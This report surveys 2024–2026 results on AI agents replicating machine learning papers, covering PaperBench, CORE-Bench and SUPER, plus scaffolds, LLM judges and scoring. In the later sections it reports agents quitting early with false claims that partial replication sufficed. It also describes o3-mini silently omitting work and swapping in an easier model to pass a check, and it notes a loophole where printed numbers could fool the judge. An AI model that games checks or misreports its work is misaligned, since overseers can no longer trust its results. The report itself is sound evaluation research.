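# How well AI agents replicate machine learning papers: reported results, 2024 to 2026

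## What a replication score measures

To replicate a machine learning paper, someone installs or writes the software, runs the experiments and checks whether the results match the published ones. Since 2024, researchers have given this task to AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, write files and work for hours without help. One reason is that published machine learning results often fail to replicate. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier effort that, without using the original code, reproduced only 162 of 255 papers. The other reason is that replication involves much of a research engineer's job, so an agent's success gives some indication of how far AI could automate AI research.

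Many of the published scores come from PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025. The best agent in the first round scored 21.0%, which means that its work met requirements carrying 21% of the available weight, averaged over 20 papers. The score is not the share of papers the agent replicated, and most of it came from partial credit.

### Rerunning, retraining and replicating from scratch

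Three different tasks go by the name of reproduction, and they differ in what the agent receives at the start.

When an agent reruns a paper's experiments, it has the original code and data, plus the trained model's weights (the numbers that training produced) if the experiment needs them. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine. At its hardest level, the agent gets the code and a README file but not the Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for rebuilding the software environment. The agent has to install the right libraries, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the output, such as a network's test accuracy after ten rounds of training. A task counts as solved only if every answer is right. Siegel and colleagues chose papers whose code they had already run successfully, so a failure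 points to the agent and not to the paper.

In retraining, the agent has the released code but no released weights, so it must train the model before it can measure anything. Training takes GPU time and creates more chances for error. In replication from scratch, the agent has none of the original code and writes everything from the paper's text.

Salunkhe and colleagues sort papers into these same three groups, which they call Run, Retrain and Reimplement, by what their authors released. Among 687 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference whose releases they could verify, 33% fell into the first group, 44% into the second and 13% into the third. The rest had inaccessible materials or no experiments. So replication from scratch, which demands the most of an agent, is the least common of the three situations, at least at this conference.

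PaperBench requires agents to replicate papers from scratch. Nearly all of its papers have public code, but the rules forbid the agent to look at it. A model may still have absorbed the code during training. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) thought this unlikely for the models of the time because the papers were recent, but warned that it could inflate later scores. The papers date from 2024, so this argument is weaker for a model trained in 2026. The risk is lower for RECLAIM's Reimplement papers, which have no official code release.

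Definitions of success also vary. RECLAIM fixes one result per paper in advance, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a standard set of satellite images. A run succeeds if the agent reaches that number, within a tolerance, through an experiment it ran itself. A PaperBench score covers all the experiments in a paper's main text. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), the agent recorded its own targets, 158 in total over twelve runs on four papers, and all twelve runs reached "completion". Completion is relative to that recorded list, so it can't be converted to a PaperBench percentage.

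### Model, scaffold and judge

The language model reads the paper and decides what to do next, but by itself it only produces text. The scaffold is the software that executes the model's commands, returns the output to the model, trims the conversation when it grows too long, and ends the run according to set rules.

PaperBench has two standard scaffolds. BasicAgent gives the model a command shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and the run ends when the model stops or time runs out. Starace and colleagues found that most models stopped far too soon, so they wrote IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to take one step at a time.

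The scaffold can change a model's score substantially. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran Google's Gemini-3-Flash on PaperBench under three scaffolds. It scored 19.3% with BasicAgent, 20.6% with IterativeAgent and 30.5% with their own system. A PaperBench score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold, even when a chart is labeled with only the model's name.

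The judge is a separate language model that grades the finished work. In Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, a UK government version of the benchmark, the attempt and the grading are separate programs, and the user picks a model for each. Evaluators use a model as judge because an expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at one paper.

### From paper to graded submission

Starace and colleagues chose PaperBench's 20 papers from the spotlight and oral presentations at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. They excluded papers that needed several networked machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or new data from human participants, and kept only papers with enough detail to make replication possible, so the sample is not random. They then worked with one author of each paper to write a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the paper has been replicated,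 the branches break this into contributions and experiments, and each leaf is a single requirement that a submission either meets or fails.

The agent receives the paper, a sheet of clarifications from its authors, and instructions, but never sees the rubric. It may use the web, except for a list of blocked sites that includes the authors' code. Ten of 646 runs used blocked material, and the evaluators scored those runs zero. The agent submits a repository with a script called reproduce.sh, which has to run everything.

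The evaluators then copy the repository to a fresh machine with one A10 GPU and run the script, with a limit of 12 hours. The agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average. Numbers from the agent's own session count toward result credit only if the script produces them again.

Finally, the judge marks every leaf as pass or fail. There are three types of leaf. The agent's instructions include a toy example to illustrate them, in which a paper reports that a Python script counts three "r"s in "strawberry".

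- A code development requirement concerns what the agent wrote: does the source code appear to contain a correct letter counter? The judge reads the code and documentation but no logs or outputs.
- An execution requirement concerns what happened on the fresh machine: did reproduce.sh run the counter? Here the judge also reads the log.
- A result match requirement concerns the outcome: does the output file contain a 3? The judge reads the script, the log and the newly created files, without the rest of the source code.

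Real requirements are narrower than this suggests. For example, the code for a reinforcement learning paper must rescale a reward and sort it into 32 bins. Result requirements often specify the direction of an effect, for instance that removing one component of a method lowers its average score in every setup. According to the instructions, results are allowed a reasonable margin of error.

Replication means matching the results, so in principle the result requirements would be enough. Starace and colleagues added the code and execution requirements so that an agent could earn credit for partial progress. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaves, of which 3,674 concern code, 4,076 execution and 566 results.

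A script that simply printed the paper's numbers might pass, because it would create new output files and the judge does not see the source code behind them when grading a result requirement. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out loopholes in general. RECLAIM is stricter. Its grading model traces each number back to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper reduces the whole score to zero.

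### The arithmetic

A leaf scores 1 or 0. Every other node in the tree scores the weighted average of its children:

$$S(\text{parent}) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \, S(\text{child}_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ reflect each child's importance to the paper relative to its siblings, not its difficulty. The score at the root is the paper's replication score, and PaperBench's headline figure is the plain average of these scores across papers.

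Take an invented paper with two contributions, A with weight 3 and B with weight 1.

| Requirement | Weight within its contribution | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A: code | 2 | pass |
| A: execution | 1 | pass |
| A: result | 1 | fail |
| B: code | 1 | pass |
| B: result | 1 | fail |

Contribution A scores (2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, and contribution B scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The paper's score is (3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.6875, or 69%, even though the agent in this example reproduced none of the paper's results.

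If the agent had left out reproduce.sh, it would also have lost the execution credit, because a submission without the script gets zero on all execution and result requirements. Both contributions would then score 0.5, and so would the paper.

Each paper contributes one twentieth of the average, regardless of how many leaves its rubric has. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves and the largest, for a paper on neural networks that solve differential equations, has 1,963. Within a rubric, a leaf's influence depends on the weights along its branch, so the small number of result requirements does not by itself mean that results carry little weight.

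### Full runs and code-only scores

In the full run described above, the evaluators execute the submitted code. A cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, skips execution, and the judge marks only the code development requirements. Both code requirements in the example passed, so the submission that scored 69% in a full run scores 100% on Code-Dev.

The variant was created to reduce costs. It needs no GPU, and Starace and colleagues report that grading costs about $10 per paper, compared with $66 in a full run. They describe the variant as a preliminary and noisy indication of performance in a full run.

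Published comparisons sometimes mix code-only scores with full-run scores. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a code-only score of 73.7% for its scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its table lists this next to 19.8% for BasicAgent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a full-run score from PaperBench. That older agent scored 35.4% on code requirements alone, so the change of measure accounts for about 16 points of the apparent 54-point gap. Some of the rest presumably comes from the newer model. The paper's table for Gemini-3-Flash also lists ReproAgent's code-only score, 39.7%, next to full-run scores from Chen and colleagues.

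### How accurate the judge is

To test their judge, Starace and colleagues had people grade replication attempts for five papers and compared the verdicts on each requirement. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, the judge reached an F1 of 0.83. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that the human graders also passed) and recall (the share of the human graders' passes that the judge also passed). A perfect judge scores 1, and random marking scored 0.49 on this test. The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human graders on about one requirement in six.

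The judge's mistakes largely cancel over hundreds of leaves if they are scattered in both directions, but consistent leniency on some kind of requirement would raise every score. The F1 figure does not distinguish between these cases. Agreement was 0.94 for results, 0.82 for execution and 0.72 for code, so the judge is weakest on the only type of requirement in a code-only score. This makes sense, since people also find it hard to tell whether code is correct just by reading it.

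RECLAIM's grading model has a similar F1 of 0.82 against human graders, but for a different decision, whether a whole run reproduced its target.

### Settings that limit comparison

PaperBench does not set the agent's running time or hardware and only encourages evaluators to report them. Cost pushes evaluators toward cheaper settings. Starace and colleagues estimate that a 12-hour attempt at one paper with OpenAI's o1 model costs about $400, so three attempts at all 20 papers cost about $24,000, plus roughly $4,000 for grading.

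Later evaluations have changed the set of papers, the tools allowed, the grading and the time limits. In its safety documentation for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used only the ten papers that need less than 10 GB of outside data each, and turned web browsing off. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) reports code-only scores on a smaller "lite" set of papers, with the standard scaffolds limited to one hour.

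| Setting | PaperBench's first runs | Later examples |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | all 20 | 10 (OpenAI); a "lite" subset (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*) |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 24 hours (Chen and colleagues); 1 hour (*What Makes AI Research Replicable?*) |
| GPU | one A10 | one H20 (Chen and colleagues) |
| Web access | yes, except blocked sites | none (OpenAI) |
| Judge model | o3-mini | GPT-5.4 (Chen and colleagues) |
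| Runs per paper | usually 3 | 1 (Hu and colleagues) |
| Scaffold | BasicAgent or IterativeAgent | purpose-built systems (Hu and colleagues; Chen and colleagues) |

More time and a larger GPU should raise an agent's score if they have any effect, and losing web access should lower it. A new judge model could move scores either way, and the F1 of 0.83 was measured for o3-mini, so it does not apply to the judge that replaces it.

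The number of runs matters most for single papers. Three attempts by the same agent (o3-mini with IterativeAgent) at one paper on statistical inference scored 68%, 54% and 14%. Averages over all 20 papers vary much less, with standard errors below one point in PaperBench's main results. So when one team runs two scaffolds under the same conditions, a ten-point gap between them is probably real. A gap of a few points between two publications could come from differences in settings alone.

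## 2024 to 2025: rerunning the authors' code, from first attempts to a solved benchmark

Agents' scores for rerunning released code rose quickly. On CORE-Bench Hard, the best agent solved 21% of the tasks in September 2024. In December 2025 an agent reached 95%, and its creators declared the benchmark solved. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the last 53 points came from a different scaffold and corrections to the grading, with the same model.

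### SUPER: little-known repositories and small experiments

*SUPER* (Bogin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could set up and run code from little-used research repositories. The papers were on text processing, dated from 2021 or later, and came from a public database that links papers to their code. The median repository had 14 stars on GitHub, compared with thousands for the code in similar benchmarks. Unpopular code tends to have little documentation, which makes it harder to run.

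The main set, Expert, has 45 complete tasks, each from a different repository. Freelance programmers solved every task to supply a reference answer. Bogin and colleagues then made the Masked set, 152 smaller problems, by deleting one part of one of these solutions, such as the lines that fix a dependency conflict, and asking the agent to fill the gap. GPT-4o wrote another 604 tasks for use in developing agents.

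Where possible, Expert tasks call for a dataset or model that the repository's documentation does not cover, so in many of them the agent has to change the code as well as run it. The experiments are small enough that no task needs a GPU or more than ten minutes of computing, and the instructions may limit the agent to the first ten examples. The correct answer is the number this reduced experiment produces, which may not appear in the paper.

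The accuracy score is the share of requested values that the agent reports correctly. A more lenient score counts landmarks, which are messages such as "training completed" that should appear along the way. Bogin and colleagues compared three scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model writes down a thought, takes an action and reads the result. ReAct-SUPER adds a command for editing files. SWE-Agent, originally a tool for fixing bugs in GitHub projects, also has commands for reading and scrolling through files. With GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, the results were:

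| Scaffold | Expert: accuracy | Expert: landmarks | Masked: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.2% | 33.6% | 37.0% |
| ReAct-SUPER | 14.4% | 42.6% | 41.6% |
| SWE-Agent | 16.3% | 36.8% | 46.1% |

The accuracy differences on the Expert set are small given that it has only 45 tasks. The gap between the Expert and Masked columns is much larger. Agents could often solve one problem in a setup but rarely all of them in sequence.

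The agents did best when an error message showed what was wrong. They solved 73% of the Masked problems about making GPU code run without a GPU, 61% of those about runtime errors and 54% of those about dependencies. They solved only 38% of the problems about configuring an experiment and 27% of those about preparing data, where they had to read the repository to learn how it worked. They often guessed instead, for example by passing a script a nonexistent n_examples option. Once they picked an approach, they stuck with it until it failed.

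### CORE-Bench in 2024: where the first agents failed

CORE-Bench appeared in the same month. Siegel and colleagues took its 90 papers from CodeOcean, a site where authors publish code together with the data and software it needs. Each paper yields one task at each of three difficulty levels, for a total of 270 tasks. On Easy, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it. On Medium, it receives the Dockerfile and instructions for using it. On Hard, it receives neither the output nor the Dockerfile. Half of the papers are for developing agents, and the scores below come from the other 45 unless noted otherwise.

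CORE-Bench gives indirect evidence about machine learning papers, because only part of the benchmark concerns machine learning. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) counts 18 computer science papers among the 45 in the test set, plus 14 from social science and 13 from medicine. Machine learning is just one area of computer science, and slightly more than half of the tasks use R, a statistics language uncommon in machine learning.

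Siegel and colleagues tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose scaffold, and their own variant of it, CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent adds an automatic check that the answer file has the right format, and hints such as installing all dependencies before running anything. The changes took a few days. With GPT-4o:

| Scaffold | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| CORE-Agent | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |

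CORE-Agent scored almost as well on Medium as on Easy, so running a supplied command was not much of an obstacle. The 36-point drop from Medium to Hard came from having to install the software and find the command. Agents would repeatedly try to install the same library without resolving the version conflict. When Siegel and colleagues raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's score on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%.

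The other big weakness was reading results. Even on Easy tasks, which came with all the code's output, CORE-Agent failed 40% of the time. It answered 88% of the questions about text correctly but only 59% of those about figures. When a paper's code produced many files, agents often took the answer from the wrong one.

### The leaderboard during 2025

A Princeton-led team then ran newer models on CORE-Bench Hard under standard conditions (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). They used two scaffolds: CORE-Agent, now built on smolagents, an open-source library for making agents, and a generalist scaffold, built on the same library, that contained no hints about the benchmark. CORE-Agent did better in 9 of 12 comparisons.

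The team's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists these scores. The table gives each model's best result with the team's own scaffolds.

| Model | Release | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 37.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 33.3% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 24.4% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 44.4% |
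| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 42.2% |

All of these models beat GPT-4o's 21.5% from 2024, but scores did not rise steadily after February. Each score comes from a single run over 45 tasks, so its standard error is around 7 points and small differences mean little. Opus 4.1's lead over Opus 4.5, for example, is four tasks. Still, the scores through November made it look as if progress had slowed.

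There were already signs that the scaffold was lowering some models' scores. In October 2025, *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) reported results on the 37 CORE-Bench Hard tasks that need no GPU. With a plain ReAct loop, o3 scored 56.8% and GPT-5 scored 45.9%, far above their results in the table. With a scaffold based on smolagents, GPT-5 scored only 13.5%. The margins of error are wide, about 16 points either way for the ReAct scores, and dropping the GPU tasks may have made the set easier. But GPT-5 did poorly with smolagents in both teams' tests. Bragg and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style loops, which made it less able to adapt to other workflows.

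### One model, two scaffolds and a grading correction

In late November 2025, the Princeton team reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini, who was not part of the team, then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, and got a far higher score. He also found errors in the grading. The team spent three days checking his results, which Sayash Kapoor announced on December 3 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

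| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, grading corrected by hand | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

The change of scaffold added 35.6 points and the corrected grading 17.7, or about a third of the total rise.

The grading errors came from how Siegel and colleagues built the answer key. They ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the results. If all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a wrong answer. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. Kapoor's announcement lists eight affected tasks, all of which the team marked correct after checking the agent's work. The team removed a ninth task because its code needed a dataset from a web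 address that no longer worked. In the two tasks still unsolved, the agent had failed to resolve dependency problems and to identify the right results.

Nobody regraded the CORE-Agent run, so it is unclear exactly how much of its gap with Claude Code came from the scaffold and how much from grading. Regrading could have raised CORE-Agent's score to at most 27 of 44, or 61%, which is still 34 points behind Claude Code. This assumes that it failed all eight affected tasks under the old rules and that the team would have marked them all correct.

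Nobody had noticed the errors earlier because, when the best agents solved a fifth of the tasks, they seldom got far enough to give a right answer that the grader would reject. As agents solve more of the sound tasks, faulty ones make up a growing share of the tasks that remain.

Claude Code did not help every model equally. Kapoor's announcement compares four, all with the original automatic grading:

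| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Kapoor said the team was unsure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have trained its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

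The better result was also cheaper. Running the whole benchmark cost $87 with Claude Code and $169 with CORE-Agent, according to the leaderboard's pages for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*.

### What the coding agents did differently

Nadgir and colleagues later looked for the reasons in agents' transcripts. They compared CORE-Agent with the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenCode. The transcripts came from 390 new runs on a corrected version of the benchmark, so they don't directly explain the December result. They do show that the same model worked differently depending on the scaffold.

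One difference between the agents was how they read results. Many questions about a figure can be answered from the numbers behind it. With Opus 4.5, CORE-Agent read answers off an image in 62% of runs and Claude Code in 3%. With GPT-5.4, the rates were 56% for CORE-Agent and 1% for Codex. When the paper's code had run cleanly, 93% of the answers read from images were correct. About half were correct when the agent had abandoned the original code or given up on the task, and CORE-Agent's lower scores came largely from these cases.

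The agents also dealt with broken code differently. When they found the cause of an error and fixed it, they succeeded in 95% of cases, compared with 68% when they threw out the original implementation and wrote their own. Codex used direct fixes 82% of the time and CORE-Agent 49%. Task difficulty could explain part of the gap in success rates, since an agent is more likely to start over on a hard task. But the gap was just as large (96% against 68%) on the 26 papers where different runs tried both approaches.

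A machine learning task shows both habits. The agents had to rerun an image or data classifier in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, and report its accuracy measure. When Codex and OpenCode, both with GPT-5.4, ran the code, it crashed because a file path was too long for PyTorch's parallel workers. Each agent worked out the cause, turned the parallel workers off and finished the run. CORE-Agent, with the same model, found that the links to the data were broken. It searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from a different experiment.

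By 2026 the typical failure had changed too. Of 56 failures in these runs, 18 came from computing or reporting the wrong quantity and 14 from running out of time during repeated attempts at a fix. Only six came directly from dependency problems, all with OpenCode.

### The corrected benchmark

The December corrections fixed errors that made scores too low. Nadgir and colleagues also searched for errors that made scores too high. They found 20 tasks that an agent could answer without reproducing anything. In one, an agent could guess the label of a blue line in a plot from the plotting library's default color order. In another, it could count rows in a table that came with the paper. They also found 15 tasks with outright errors, including four of the 20. They removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten new ones, and named the resulting set of 39 tasks CORE-Bench v1.1.

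Scores stayed high, so shortcuts were not the main reason for the 95%. Opus 4.5 with Claude Code solved 89.7% of the new version. The scaffold comparison came out differently, though:

| Model on CORE-Bench v1.1 | CORE-Agent | Claude Code or Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

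For Opus 4.5, the 36-point gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code shrank to 8 points, or three tasks. The tasks had changed, and Nadgir and colleagues gave CORE-Agent five hours per task but the coding agents only 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had computed the right answer but not yet submitted it. So the doubling of Opus 4.5's score in December 2025 is real for the settings used then, but it is not a good estimate of how much Claude Code helps in general.

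Of Kapoor's hypotheses, a mismatch between particular models and scaffolds fits these results better than the idea that CORE-Agent's instructions held back stronger models. If the instructions were the problem, Opus 4.6 should have done badly with CORE-Agent, but it solved every task. GPT-5.4's 44-point gap also supports a mismatch, and is far too large to be chance.

The slow progress on the 2025 leaderboard therefore looks mostly like an artifact. GPT-5, released in August 2025, never got above 26.7% there, but it scored 84.6% on v1.1 with Codex CLI. The tasks and grading had improved in between, and Codex may have too, but corrected tasks alone seem unlikely to account for the 58-point difference. The version of a scaffold can also matter, since GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher with one version of Codex CLI than with a later one, in which the agent ran fewer commands and wrote far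 less.

### Beyond CORE-Bench's papers

Agents can now almost always rerun research code if it is already known to run, it takes less than 45 minutes, and the question concerns one clearly labeled result. Siegel and colleagues chose CORE-Bench tasks that met all of these conditions and also had a README, a simple launch command and results that vary little between runs. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes the reliance on CodeOcean as a clear bias toward projects that are already reproducible. Agents also pass CORE-Bench by matching the code's output, and nobody checked whether that output agrees with the paper. The success rate is much lower with less selective screening, though the models differ: Salunkhe and colleagues' best agent reproduced 41% of recent machine learning papers whose authors had released code, data and weights.

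The choice of fields seems to matter less. Nadgir and colleagues assembled another 19 tasks, mainly from engineering and physics, and ran 12 configurations of Codex CLI on them, with scores from 84% to 100%. Only two of the tasks were in computer science, so the results provide little evidence about machine learning.

SUPER is closer to ordinary machine learning code, and agents had not solved it when Bragg and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of its Expert set in 2025. GPT-5 with a ReAct loop scored 41.1%, compared with 16.3% for the best agent of 2024. Almost every other agent they tested scored below 25%, including GPT-5 with the smolagents scaffold, which scored 3.6%. They did not test Claude Code or Codex, which made a large difference on CORE-Bench, so 41.1% probably understates what coding agents could do on SUPER at the time.

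Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small trial on papers they had not checked in advance. Five team members, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, working alone in 25 sessions and with Codex and GPT-5.4 in another 25. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.1 times as long as those with it, and only sessions without it hit the three-hour limit, five in all. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the team member only had to start it.

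Ten of the 20 papers were in machine learning, and for eight of these, at least one attempt matched the published number. However, all ten had won awards at major conferences and had available code and data, and some of the targets were easy, such as the number of dialogues in a training set. The participants had also co-written the study and knew when they were using the agent, which could have affected how long they took.

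In repeated runs on v1.1, Codex agents solved 93% of the tasks but reported an average confidence of only 32%. Their confidence fell when commands had failed during a run, but those failures were unrelated to whether the final answer was right. None of the five models tested was better than chance at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, so users still need another way to find the few reruns that went wrong.

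## April 2025: the first PaperBench results

Agents did much worse when they had to write the code themselves. Starace and colleagues released PaperBench on April 2, 2025, with results for six models. None scored above 21.0% with the standard scaffold, BasicAgent. When the team modified the scaffold by removing the agents' option to stop and changing the prompts, o1 nearly doubled its score and overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been well ahead.

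### Six models with BasicAgent

Each model attempted each of the 20 papers three times, making 60 runs per model. Each run could last up to 12 hours and had one A10 GPU. The agent was given the paper, the clarifications and the instructions, along with internet access, a key for downloading models and datasets from the Hugging Face website, and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models in case an experiment needed them.

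Three of the six were reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, both set to high effort, and DeepSeek's R1. The test used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Starace and colleagues also wanted to test the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but couldn't finish the runs because of Anthropic's usage limits.

The last two columns of the table are counts from the run-by-run scores in the paper's appendix. A run was disqualified if the agent used blocked material, such as the authors' code.

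| Model | Reasoning model | Replication score | Runs that scored zero | Runs disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 21.0% ± 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| o1 | yes | 13.2% ± 0.3 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 6.0% ± 0.3 | 13 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | no | 4.1% ± 0.1 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | 3.2% ± 0.2 | 16 | 6 |
| o3-mini | yes | 2.6% ± 0.2 | 14 | 0 |

The errors are standard errors across the three repeats, so they measure how much a score would vary if the same agent tried the same 20 papers again, but not how much it would vary with different papers. Judging by how much Claude's scores differ from paper to paper, another 20 papers of the same kind could easily have moved its average by 2 points or more. Even so, its lead over o1 is too large to be chance, and so is o1's lead over the other four.

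The order at the bottom is less certain. Gemini's 3.2% matches the average of its first two runs per paper, but including the third run raises the average to about 4.5%, slightly above GPT-4o's score. Claude's scores in the appendix average 19.8%, not 21.0%, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Hu and colleagues also list 19.8% for this agent.

Claude earned nearly all of its credit for code, and met only 0.7% of the result requirements by weight. Some press coverage mistook the scores for success rates. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test* reported that Claude had a 21 percent success rate in reproducing the papers' results.

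### How the attempts failed

Starace and colleagues read several of the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong. They do not report how common each failure was.

Every model except Claude often ended its run before the time was up, saying either that it had finished the replication or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. They usually justified stopping by claiming that the task called for only a partial replication. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent that it may not be able to finish everything and will get partial credit, but they also require it to keep working until the time runs out or it has reproduced all of the core contributions.

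Most models stopped early even though BasicAgent included measures to prevent it. The team built BasicAgent from a simple agent in Inspect, the UK AI Safety Institute's evaluation software. In preliminary tests, models described a plan without calling any tools, read only part of the paper, or submitted their work almost immediately. Reasoning models such as o1 were especially likely to attempt the whole task in a single huge message containing several pieces of code. The team therefore renamed the submit tool "end task" and used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) to tell the model, partly in capital letters, to work in small steps and not to stop until it had replicated every result.

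None of the agents worked out how best to use the limited time. The models could write detailed plans with many steps but didn't carry them out. Starace and colleagues see this as a general weakness on long tasks.

The submitted scripts also ran for an average of only 5.5 minutes out of the 12 hours available, although the instructions gave a limit of seven days. Most of these papers train or fine-tune neural networks, often on several datasets and with several competing methods, and one A10 GPU could rarely finish those experiments in a few minutes. Some scripts presumably crashed, while others ran a much smaller version of the experiments or only a few of them. The average doesn't show which was most common.

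o3-mini had particular trouble with tools. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, describes a similar problem in a test where models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. o3-mini scored 0%. It kept calling a "bash" tool that did not exist, even though the prompts repeatedly told it to use Python. BasicAgent has a bash tool, so this exact mistake would have done no harm in PaperBench, but a model that confuses tool formats will struggle with any scaffold that depends on them.

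The same report has an example of false completion. One task was to set up a server for the language model Mistral 7B. o3-mini sometimes passed the automatic check, but people who inspected those runs found that it had left out major parts of the task without saying so. In several runs, it had used an easier model instead.

### IterativeAgent: no way to stop early

To build IterativeAgent, Starace and colleagues made three changes to BasicAgent:

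1. They removed the "end task" tool, so a run continued until the time limit.
2. They told the model, each time they called it, to take only the next step toward replicating the paper. If it replied without using a tool, the scaffold sent a message that told it to continue, reminded it that it had plenty of time, and asked it to start with the most important parts of the paper.
3. They replaced the system prompt. The new one asks for small steps and a clean codebase. It leaves out BasicAgent's demands for a complete replication and its reminder to check that reproduce.sh works, although the task instructions still advise the agent to test the script.

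They tested three of the six models this way, again for 12 hours:

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent | Change in points | Papers with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% ± 0.3 | 24.4% ± 0.7 | +11.2 | 20 of 20 |
| o3-mini | 2.6% ± 0.2 | 8.5% ± 0.8 | +5.9 | 18 of 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% ± 0.8 | 16.1% ± 0.1 | −4.9 | 6 of 20 |

o1 improved on every paper, and the whole gain came from code requirements. For o3-mini, the number of runs that scored zero fell from 14 to 2. But more than a third of its gain came from one paper, on statistical inference, where its average rose from 2% to 46%.

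Giving o1 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score by 1.6 points, to 26.0% ± 0.3, a gain only about twice the standard error of the difference. On the few papers where the team graded o1's work at several points during the run, its score had mostly leveled off after the first hour. Early stopping therefore explains much of o1's low score with BasicAgent, but o1 used the extra hours poorly once it had to continue.

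Claude seldom stopped early, so it had less to gain from losing the "end task" tool. Its lower score therefore probably comes from the new prompts, which Starace and colleagues think suit OpenAI's reasoning models better than Claude. They also suspect that Claude could beat o1's 24.4% if it kept BasicAgent's prompts and lost only the option to stop, but they did not test this. That seems doubtful, because Claude already used most of its time and would need another 3.4 points from a change that mainly gives it more time.

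### Two scaffolds, two rankings

Claude led o1 by 7.8 points with BasicAgent and did better on 15 of the 20 papers, but o1 led by 8.3 points with IterativeAgent and did better on 16. Both gaps are many times larger than the standard errors, so each ranking holds for its scaffold, but neither shows which model is better at replication in general.

Comparing each model's best score doesn't show which is better either. o1 leads by 3.4 points, but Starace and colleagues designed IterativeAgent to fix a problem that o1 had and Claude mostly didn't. They made no similar effort to fix Claude's weaknesses, and they describe all of their results as a first baseline, not as the limit of what the models could do. The much-quoted 21.0% is the best score with BasicAgent, and o1 scored higher than that with IterativeAgent.

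o3-mini scored far below both o1 and Claude with either scaffold. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to stop early, but nobody ran them with IterativeAgent at the time, so their scores may be too low by an unknown amount.

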